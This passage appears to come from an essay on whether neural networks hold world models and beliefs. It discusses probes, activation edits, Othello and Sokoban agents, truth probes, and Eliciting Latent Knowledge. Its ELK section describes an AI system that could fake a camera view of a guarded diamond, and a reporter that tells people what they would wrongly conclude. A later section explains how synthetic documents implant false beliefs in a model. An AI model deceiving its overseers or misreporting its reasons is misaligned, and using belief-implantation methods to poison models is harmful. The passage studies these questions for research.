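Two different belief states can give the same odds for the next symbol. After 0 then 1, the next symbol is a toss. After 1 then 0, it is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal chances. The odds are even in both cases, but the symbol after next is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a three-quarters chance of being 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two states as the same would do worse one step later unless it could recover the difference from earlier symbols.

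Shai and colleagues first trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. A linear probe on 64 activations reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when they shuffled the belief states before fitting the probe, so neither an untrained network nor the probe alone explains it. But the belief state in this process can also be worked out from the correct probabilities for the next symbol, so the result fails Li and colleagues' "emergent" condition.

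Stronger evidence came from another process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the belief states read from the network closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95), while the odds for the next symbol explained them much less well (R² = 0.31). The probe needed activations from all the layers together. A transformer can also solve this task without a linear representation of the belief states, as someone has shown by building one by hand.

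These processes had at most five hidden states, but Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, found similar results in six ready-made language models. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them new and unlikely to be in its training data. They trained each probe on 1,000 positions in a sequence. The model in their main example had 4,096 activations per layer, enough for a probe to fit even shuffled belief states at those positions. On 4,000 other positions, the best probes for each combination of model and process reached an R² of 0.83 to 0.99, while probes trained on shuffled belief states did very badly. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that transformers trained on sequences from two interacting agents carry a separate, linearly readable distribution for each agent.

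A belief state in this sense is the same kind of thing as the belief that Fox and Tishby defined, and an outsider can calculate it without looking inside the agent. The experiments showed that the network's activations also contain it in a simple form. The activations may therefore represent the distribution, but representing a two-thirds chance of a toss is not the same as believing that a toss is next. These small networks used the distribution only to predict symbols. A batting robot that stored a distribution over a hidden ball's position, and used it to decide how to swing, would be closer to having a belief in the ordinary sense. Shai and colleagues had not tested whether the network updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes a mechanism by which transformers might do so within the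 limits of their design.

### Used but hard to see

Researchers without a theory of what to look for often begin with whatever varies most in the activations. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a network trained to report two properties of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was a complicated nonlinear function. The network got both right on new inputs, and its last step read both in the same way. Yet in the layer just before that step, the easy property explained more than 50 per cent of the variation in activations and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

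A plot of the main patterns of variation showed clear clusters for the easy property and nothing obvious for the hard one. Comparisons between networks were misleading too. The network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property, and very different from one that computed only the hard property. This is partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap. It is also partly because networks can compute a nonlinear property in several ways, which spreads its effects over more activations.

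A linear probe trained for the hard property would have found it, since the network's last step was also a linear readout of that layer. But researchers might not think to train one. Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the properties that are easiest to see. In a batting network, they might find the ball's colour and which side of the image it is on, but miss a faint signal for time to contact that determines when the bat moves.

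Even a researcher who knew what to look for could not read some computations. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A batting controller that worked this way could subtract the distance a ball had travelled from its starting distance while both were encrypted, and no simple probe could read either number. Lampinen and colleagues note that such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that the need for efficiency may lead trained networks to use simpler formats. The Pong agent probably didn't encrypt the ball's position, but it might have stored it in a form that a linear probe could not read to the exact pixel.

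## Editing activations to see whether they are used

If a probe can read the ball's distance from a network's activations, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Suppose two activations in a batting network, a and c, both equal the ball's distance in metres, and the later layers time the swing from c alone. A probe could read the distance perfectly from a, even though the network doesn't use a. Li and colleagues think this could easily happen in practice, because a probe can combine so many activations.

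Activations a and c have the same value on every real pitch, so recording more pitches wouldn't show which one is idle. An engineer has to set them to different values. When the ball is 12 m away, setting a to 10 doesn't change the swing, but setting c to 10 makes it happen earlier. Researchers call this kind of deliberate change an intervention.

### What an edit has to change

Li and colleagues turn this into a condition on world models. With g again as the probe, z as the activations and f₂ as the later part of the network, a world model is causally complete if there is a function φ₂ such that

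f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z))

The value of a causally complete model is enough to work out the output without looking at any other activation. Suppose every pitch comes at 40 m/s and the network outputs only how long to wait before swinging. If its representation of the ball's distance is causally complete, 12 m always gives a wait of 0.15 s and 10 m always gives 0.10 s, so editing the representation from 12 m to 10 m must bring the swing forward by 0.05 s. If the edit only made the timing erratic, the network would be sensitive to the edited activations, but it wouldn't be using them as a distance.

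Complete models may exist in small networks with artificial tasks, such as adding numbers on a clock face, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT. Their weaker condition requires the model to fix only one aspect of the output:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Here h picks out the aspect, which must vary because any model could "predict" something that never changes. If the batting network also chose the height of the bat, the distance might determine the timing of the swing but not the height. The distance would then be a partial causal model.

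An idle activation like a can satisfy both equations on every real pitch, because a always agrees with c. To establish causality, Li and colleagues therefore suggest also testing the equations on activations that no real input produces.

Their example of a partial causal model comes from Alec Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activation of one neuron was an excellent predictor of whether a review was favourable. When they held this neuron at zero while the network wrote text, people judged the text negative, and when they held it at one, people judged it positive. The neuron affected the tone of the text, but it couldn't determine the next character. A later paper questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction, although Li and colleagues find its results unclear. They describe the neuron as a model of the writer's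 feelings. It could equally be a model of the tone of the text so far, since the edit would change the text in the same way in either case.

### Playing for a board that never occurred

The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some effort.

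Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves, only to predict the next move. It never saw a board, and nothing in a move such as "D3" indicated which player made it or where D3 was. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, they trained another copy on data that excluded every game opening with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02 per cent.

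They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2 per cent at that layer of an untrained network.

To test whether the network used this board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the colour of one disc on it. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as the other colour, then let the network continue. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because after an edit to a single layer, later layers still used unedited information and partly restored the original colour.

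The test was whether the network now predicted the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If that board had N legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the network's N most likely moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on boards that could occur in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce. Errors come in pairs because each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means that at most 6 edits in 100 left any errors.

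Linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. These probes reached an accuracy of 99.6 per cent, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded about 75 per cent. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so a probe for black has to reverse how it interprets the activations every turn, which a weighted sum can't do.

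This also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned "yours" into "mine" on a square by adding one fixed vector (a list of numbers) to the activations at each layer. They could also erase a disc. They found that the network also represents which discs the latest move flipped. The table gives the average number of errors on the edited board with and without each edit.

| Edit | Source | Without edit | With edit |
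|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, possible board | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, impossible board | Li, Hopkins and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Remove the mark of a just-flipped disc | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

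The vector that makes the disc on C4 "mine" is the same in every game, but the moves that become legal depend on the other discs. The vector therefore can't simply contain the new legal moves. The network must combine the edited disc with the rest of the board it represents to compute them, which is good evidence that it uses this representation.

But the network doesn't always need the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the fully correct board. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Edits in the second half of the game still worked, with errors falling from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use more than one method at once.

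### Other networks and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves. When trained on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a mapping that aligned one model's activations with another's, and found a high degree of similarity, which they consider much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But they compared the models' final layers, and networks that predict the same moves should have similar activations just before the output whether or not they use an internal representation of the board to predict them.

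*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) repeated the edits on networks that had learned new versions of Othello. In one version, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. In networks that had learned both this game and ordinary Othello, probe directions from ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in the other game almost as well as that game's own directions. These networks seem to represent "my disc on C4" the same way under both sets of rules.

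Another version kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The network learned the same arrangement under both sets of names, but in different orientations. The probe directions for the two sets had a similarity of only 0.03, where 1 means identical. Applying a single rotation to all the directions in one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way.

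Two other papers look more closely at the board that the probes find. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with move summaries that ignore flipping, such as who played on a square and how long ago. It concludes that the case for a world model is strongest when the labels are "mine" and "yours". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are separate concepts, which independent probes for each square ignore. It reports that the probes' directions share structure, which counts against the idea that the network learned each square as a wholly separate fact.

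### A board made of local rules

The network seems to work out this board with many small rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier research, in which a neuron responds when the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then pushes the network's representation of the board towards having the opponent's discs on B4, C4 and D4. The rule doesn't check whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

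Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree that applies at most four successive tests to the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing the well-explained neurons with their trees left the network's predictions accurate, while removing the neurons sharply reduced their accuracy.

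Singh and colleagues also switched off only the neurons that responded to one pattern of three squares that makes a move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions with that pattern. This happened in 0.76 per cent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The effect was specific to the pattern but mostly incomplete, and they infer that they are missing other mechanisms.

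The network apparently has different rules for different squares, while a person flips discs by one rule that works anywhere on the board. This suggests that the network may have a bag of heuristics instead of a world model. I think the successful edits on impossible boards are only weak evidence against this. No rule of thumb could have been fitted to those boards in training, but a board can be impossible as a whole while every line of three or four discs on it is ordinary, and a collection of local rules would handle it well.

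The edits also overwrite the output of the early rules, so they test how the network uses its representation of the board but not how reliably it computes that representation.

Changing the list of moves tests the early rules more directly. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an earlier result from Vafa and others about a network trained on championship games instead of random ones. The network sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a few of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not treat identical boards differently in this way. But Cao and colleagues found that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises through the game, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58.

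Whether the bag of heuristics is a world model depends partly on which kind of world model one means. A state model only has to match the board and affect the moves, and the network's internal representation of the board does both. Li and colleagues' definition does not depend on how a network arrives at the state. Suppose a batting network computed the ball's distance using hundreds of rules about white patches in different parts of the image, then used that distance to time its swing. It would still be using a distance, but the rules would matter when a new kind of ball made many of them fail together.

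The case for a predictive model is weaker, because no single part of the network seems to contain the rule for how a move changes the board. But this may be due more to how transformers work than to Othello. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time would take about 60 layers, and the network has eight. It has to work out the effects of many moves in parallel, and local rules that correct one another may be a sensible way to do that.

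Li and colleagues seem right to conclude that the network has a world model that explains only part of its behaviour. Some people have claimed more. According to *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and connected this with understanding. The paper accepts that the edits reveal a board representation with a role in prediction, but argues that calling it a world model isn't enough to establish understanding.

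### A mouse and a warehouse

The Othello network predicts moves but has no goal in the game. Researchers have also edited the activations of agents that had no built-in model of their surroundings and learned to reach goals by trial and error.

In 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. Its designers had trained it with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Turner and colleagues found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like the picture of the maze) that were most active where the cheese was. They could often send the mouse to another part of the maze by creating a strong activation at the matching point in just one of these channels. They described their control as partial, and it worked better for places near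 the mouse's usual route to the corner.

The edit shows that the channels influence where the mouse goes, but what they represent is less clear. Editing a channel that represents "the cheese is here" would have the same effect as editing one that represents "go here", because the mouse's only response to cheese is to go to it. The network also receives the whole maze as input at every step, so the channels may do little more than pass on the cheese's position.

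By contrast, an agent can't copy a plan from the picture, because a plan concerns moves the agent hasn't made. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto marked squares. The keeper can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's network is recurrent and runs several rounds of computation before each move.

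Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the keeper would next step onto it and the direction in which the keeper would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed a route that the agent later followed, and the route often improved when the agent had extra rounds of computation before moving. To test whether the agent used this internal route, they built levels with a short route and a longer one. When they added the probes' vectors at chosen squares to mark out the longer route, the agent usually took it. This is stronger evidence of an inner model than the mouse provides, because the edited states concern the future and the agent's behaviour followed them over many moves.

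Similar evidence comes from chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, reports that the engine Leela represents the best future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its output in certain positions.

### When an edit misleads

A large enough change to a network's activations, in almost any direction, will alter its behaviour. Setting the distance in a batting network to 500 m would therefore reveal little about how it handles ordinary pitches. Chawla and colleagues added a vector at all eight layers, as did Nanda and colleagues, and warn that this may be a stronger intervention than necessary. But an edit that has no effect is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the edited state, because the edit may have been too weak. Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the Othello network changed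 its predictions, perhaps because later layers reversed the effect of earlier edits.

A subtler problem is that an edit can produce exactly the predicted behaviour through a route the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this as an interpretability illusion in 2023. Their argument works in a batting network with one more activation. As before, a and c both equal the ball's distance, and the later layers ignore a. The new activation, b, is zero on every real pitch, but the later layers would respond to it if it weren't. They calculate the distance as

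distance used = 2b + c

A researcher who doesn't know this finds that a + b equals the ball's distance on every pitch and edits that sum. The ball is 6 m away, so a is 6, b is 0 and c is 6. To raise the sum to 10, the researcher adds 2 to both a and b. The later layers now calculate 2b + c = 2 × 2 + 6 = 10, and the robot swings exactly as it would for a ball at 10 m. The edit works even though a is idle, b is dormant, and c, which normally carries the distance, hasn't changed.

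Holding the sum constant wouldn't expose the mistake either. If the researcher fixed a + b at 10 on every pitch, the robot would always swing as if the ball were at 10 m, and the sum would look necessary. Editing a and b separately does expose it, as does noticing that the edit gave b a value it never has on a real pitch.

Makelov and colleagues found such cases in language models, and also a case where an edit worked through the pathway that earlier research had identified. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it would also rule out explanations that seem good. They blamed the illusions found in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits. Real networks could still behave as in the batting example, but it is unclear how often they do.

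The risk is greatest when researchers choose a direction because editing it has the desired effect, since that search can find a dormant pathway as easily as one the network normally uses. The Othello researchers chose directions that let a probe read the board. Giving weight to an activation that never varies doesn't make a probe more accurate, so this illusion is less likely there. A dormant pathway may be enough for someone who only wants to control a network, but it doesn't show what the network represents on an ordinary pitch.

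### Moving the ball inside a bat-swinger

Suppose a trained batting robot also turns a second camera to follow the ball and sounds a horn when the ball comes within 9 m. The second camera stands level with the robot and 6 m to one side. An engineer has a probe that seems to read the ball's distance and wants to know whether the robot uses the number the probe reads.

The best time for the edit is just after a screen hides the ball from both cameras, because a new image could otherwise restore the true distance. The ball is 12 m away and flying level at 40 m/s. The engineer changes the estimated distance to 8 m and leaves the estimated speed unchanged. If the robot uses one estimate of distance for everything, its behaviour should change as follows.

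| Output | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swing | After 0.15 s | After 0.05 s |
| Horn | After 0.075 s | At once |
| Direction of the second camera at that moment | 63° from the line to the robot | 53° from the line to the robot |
| Height of the bat | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If only the swing changes, the engineer has probably edited a countdown or a signal that triggers the bat. The robot might also keep a separate distance for each task, and each would pass a test that checked only that task's output. Because the mouse had only one output, editing its channels couldn't show whether they meant "cheese" or "go here", but there are fewer possible interpretations when a robot uses the ball's position in several ways.

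The engineer should also guard against a dormant pathway. The engineer could copy in the relevant activations from a real pitch with the ball 8 m away, instead of pushing the activations until the probe reads 8 m, and check that none of them takes a value it never has in normal play. Pushes of the same size in random directions should not produce the same pattern of changes. If the edit passes these checks, the second camera will turn towards a point 8 m from the robot while the ball is still 12 m away, as it should if the robot's inner state represents the ball's position and the edit has made that representation wrong.

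## Whether language models have beliefs

An engineer who edits a batting robot's estimate of the ball's position can check the result against a real ball. A language model's output is mostly text, and people often want to know whether that text is sincere. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) imagine a company that uses a language model to interview job candidates and recommend whom to hire. The model gives a reason for each recommendation, but it may have relied on the candidate's race or gender instead. To call the stated reason a lie, the company would need to show that the model believed otherwise. Plans to detect lying in language models, or to make models report what they know, therefore assume that a model has states that count as beliefs.

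### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem using an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes recent video from a camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Some of these actions may be too complicated for people to follow, and might end with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take account of the tampering, so in some sense it "knows" that the camera is misleading.

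Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply the right answers only for situations they can understand, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" answers from the predictor's representation of the vault. If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator finds the position that holds the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. If the diamond is gone but the video would convince a person that it is safe, only the translator reports that it is gone.

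The training score can't distinguish these reporters, just as a batting score can't distinguish a reactive policy from a modelling one when every ball is in plain view. If the people who supply the answers sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that a prize competition drew 197 proposed solutions, most of which explored approaches the organisation had already considered.

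Addressing the problem also requires saying what it means for a predictor to know something. One working criterion, proposed in online discussion of the report, is that a model knows the value of X when it behaves differently depending on X in order to lower its loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. Its proponent admits that it isn't well defined and prefers to focus on cases where a model obviously knows something. The reactive controller meets the criterion for time to contact, and arguably for distance too if every pitch comes at the same speed.

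A linear regression also uses its inputs to lower its error, but one participant in the discussion said that it has no latent knowledge, presumably because there are no steps between its inputs and its output. The same participant thought that a three-layer network could have latent knowledge even if every layer were linear, although a linear regression can compute anything that such a network can. If only the network has latent knowledge, then knowledge depends on the steps inside a system as well as on what the system does.

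Another proposal is that a system knows something only if a slightly altered version of the system could report it with little computation. Under this proposal, a robot with an encrypted copy of the rules of baseball would not know the rules, although they follow from what it stores.

One critic of the project objects that a system may represent things it doesn't believe. To predict a burglary, for example, the predictor might track what the thief and the guard each believe. If the guard is nearly always right, the reporter could learn to read off the predictor's representation of the guard's beliefs, and its answers would be wrong whenever the guard was fooled. A predictor might also have specialised parts that disagree, in which case reading one of them wouldn't reliably show what the whole system believes. The same critic worries that a reporter trying to infer a system's implicit beliefs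 might infer too much, filling gaps with its own guesses.

### Four standards

Economists can find out how strongly a person believes something by offering money. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a ball went over a fence. The economist asks for a probability x and promises to pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it did and 1 − x² dollars if it didn't. The person's expected payment is highest, at 79 cents, if they answer honestly with 0.7, compared with 70 cents if they answer 1.

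This method doesn't work for a language model, which can't spend money and may not value it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that the behaviour of language models was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, because the models only produced text. That is less true now that models also work as agents, using computers over many steps. Researchers can also read and change every activation in a language model and restart it from exactly the same state, which they can't do with a person.

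Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, which would mark sentences as true or false, or as more or less likely, and help determine what the model writes. They accept that many theories of belief don't require one. Their four standards for such a representation are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and it can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

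Accuracy means that a probe's readings should mostly be true on subjects where the model can be expected to be right. Otherwise the supposed beliefs couldn't help to explain why the model performs well. (A linguist learning an unknown language likewise begins by assuming only that its speakers are right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining.) In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did very well by this standard. Their data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but none with "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

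A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two activations that respond to these four sentences as follows.

| Sentence | First activation | Second activation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Penguins can fly | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The first activation is positive when the sentence is true. The second is positive when the sentence would be true without the "not". Both activations separate the top two sentences equally well, so a probe trained only on those sentences may add the activations together. It then classifies the top two correctly but can't distinguish between the bottom two. A probe that used only the first activation would classify all four correctly.

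Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler reported in 2024 that several language models have one direction in their activations that separates true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, and another that separates them the opposite way when they do. The early probes therefore failed because they measured the wrong thing and missed a signal that was there.

Some other properties are harder than negation to separate from truth. The training sentences have to be settled facts, which are usually easy to check online and accepted by most Westerners, so a probe could be tracking either of these properties instead of truth. In the vault example, a reporter that learned what people believe would be a human simulator.

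Coherence concerns how the readings fit together. If a probe reads "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also read "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. It should also work on claims joined together, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent set of beliefs won't include both that it is even and that it is odd.

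In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used a version of this requirement to train probes without labels for which sentences were true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes were fragile too, and argued that coherence isn't enough to identify belief because too many other things are coherent. For example, the sentences that are true in the Sherlock Holmes stories are fairly coherent, and a model trained on the stories may represent those sentences.

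Uniformity means one decoding method should work across subjects, so that a probe trained on the locations of cities also works for the sizes of numbers. Such a probe would let researchers read a model's opinion on questions whose answers they don't know. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction could differ even between closely related groups of sentences, such as statements that a city is in a country and statements that it isn't. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. The two-direction pattern may explain much of this difference, but it doesn't show that a single probe will work for every subject.

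Whether a model meets this standard depends partly on the researchers' tools. Marks and Tegmark also found that more complicated sentences are easier to read at later layers, as one might expect if the model evaluates the parts before the whole. A method that read each kind of sentence at the right layer could count as uniform even though a single fixed probe would fail. If a model had five unrelated ways of marking sentences as true and used all of them, Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it had beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Someone building a lie detector for that model would need to find all five.

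Use requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark tested this by asking a model whether a statement was true and then editing the activations that seemed to mark it as true or false. This can show that the activations affect answers to questions about truth, but not that they affect anything else. Similarly, an edit that changed only the batting robot's swing might have altered just a countdown.

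Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test. A researcher tells a model that it is raining and gives it a choice of recommending an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If the researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model recommends the newspaper, the edit has changed its practical advice. They offer this as an illustration, not an experimental result. They also point out that such tests are hard to design for beliefs in general, because a belief's effects depend on other factors. For example, a model that tries to deceive someone needs an accurate view of the facts as much as one that tries to inform them.

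Nearly all the evidence from truth probes comes from sentences the model was probably right about. If a model takes only true things to be true, a probe for truth and a probe for the model's beliefs will give the same readings. To tell these apart, researchers need cases where the model is wrong, and one way to get them is to induce errors deliberately.

### Teaching a model something false

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model's weights to change where it placed the Eiffel Tower. The model originally completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted its activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought that answer back. Certain activations in a middle layer did, so they changed the weights there to make the model produce "Rome" instead. The edited model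 also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the new fact was fragile. The model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Related edits could also depend on particular words, so that a change involving "cheese" did not affect "fromage". A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome could use the belief in either direction and, if they spoke French, in either language.

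*Believe It or Not* (2025) measures how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. Suppose the false fact is that a baseball is 22 cm wide, about the size of a soccer ball. To test generality, a researcher could ask how many baseballs fit in a cubic crate 44 cm across, without mentioning their width. A model that uses the false width will say about 8, and one that uses the true width will say about 216. To test robustness, the researcher could ask the model to check its answer, or object that a pitcher can hold a baseball in one hand. Finally, the researcher could train a probe on the model's internal representations of ordinary true and false statements, then use it to check whether the model represents the implanted fact like something it really knows.

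Neither telling the model the false fact in a prompt nor directly editing its weights produced deep belief by these measures. Training on synthetic documents often did, by all three measures. One language model writes many texts that take the false fact for granted, such as news articles and textbook pages, and the researchers train another model on them. But when an implanted fact contradicted basic knowledge of the world, the trained model tended to abandon it when challenged and to represent it differently from real knowledge.

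These results help narrow down what truth probes detect. If a probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, it can't be responding to truth itself. Nor is it responding to what most people accept, if most people would reject the falsehood. It may be detecting what the model takes to be true, or how well a statement fits the model's training text.

Some of the evidence on which documents best implant a belief is relevant here. The researchers started with poor documents that were vague, contradicted one another about the background story and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They had the language model Claude revise these in different ways. Making the documents consistent with the story, or making them state it more clearly and directly, greatly strengthened the implanted belief. Making them more realistic had much less effect. In another comparison, whether the documents cited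 famous institutions, invented ones or none made little difference.

A careful person would give less weight to a document full of blanks than to a report from a well-known institution. The effect of the training, however, seems to have depended mainly on what the documents claimed and how consistently they claimed it. This suggests that models can acquire beliefs, if that is what they are, without judging the evidence for them. The result could still be a belief, since people also come to believe things by hearing them repeated.

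The facts that resisted implantation are perhaps better evidence that the model has something like beliefs. If each fact were a separate association between words, contradicting basic knowledge shouldn't make a fact harder to implant. More likely, the model's existing knowledge of the world keeps producing answers that conflict with the new fact. But a fact about basic physics appears, directly or indirectly, in far more of the original training text than a fact about one building does, so the resistance could come from the amount of text rather than from logical connections between facts.

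### Beliefs that no active state encodes

A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though they aren't thinking about it. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, and they call a currently active belief occurrent. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network the activations encode occurrent attitudes and the weights encode dispositional ones. A model working on a crossword can thus believe that a baseball is 7.3 cm wide even if a probe finds no trace of baseballs in its activations. The belief would show only when a question made it relevant.

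Some dispositional beliefs may have no state of their own in the weights. Someone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes that Paris is in France or the Moon is made of cheese, and the same holds for any other claim placed after the "or". A system with finitely many weights can't store infinitely many such beliefs separately, but it can be disposed to accept each of them. Chalmers also holds that a system can have attitudes without a language of thought (the inner sentences that Fodor required) or an architecture built around beliefs and desires.

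Chalmers calls for "propositional interpretability", which would explain a system in terms of its attitudes to propositions. His long-term goal is a thought logger, a program that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists what the system believes, wants and intends over time. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80 per cent confidence, that moving the queen to a certain square will win. Because a complete log could be infinite, the logger might list only active judgements, or search for a particular belief on request.

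Finding which concepts are active in a model isn't enough to tell what it believes. The concepts of killing and of humans are both active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a model that represents that a loan applicant will be refused might be predicting a refusal, aiming for one, or supposing one for the sake of argument.

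Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for finding concepts, illustrate the gap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained one with 34 million units on their model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 units were active at any time. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified that unit, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge.

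A state that responds to both words and pictures, and that affects what the model writes, is a better candidate for a concept than the modelling controller's estimates of the ball's position and speed, which only serve to time a swing. But the state could also respond to other bridges. And a model that keeps writing about a bridge may not be able to use the same state to plan a journey or estimate the bridge's weight. To show that it can, researchers would need to edit the state and follow the effects through many tasks, as with the edit that moved the batting robot's second camera as well as its bat.

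Combining concepts into propositions is a further step. Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Japan. A list of its active concepts would contain both names and both countries, but it would be the same if the two people swapped countries. Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024) used some probes to find the names and countries, and another to find which name the model has bound to which country. Together, the probes can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This is some evidence of the recombination that Evans required for thought, although it covers only a few kinds of fact in miniature worlds.

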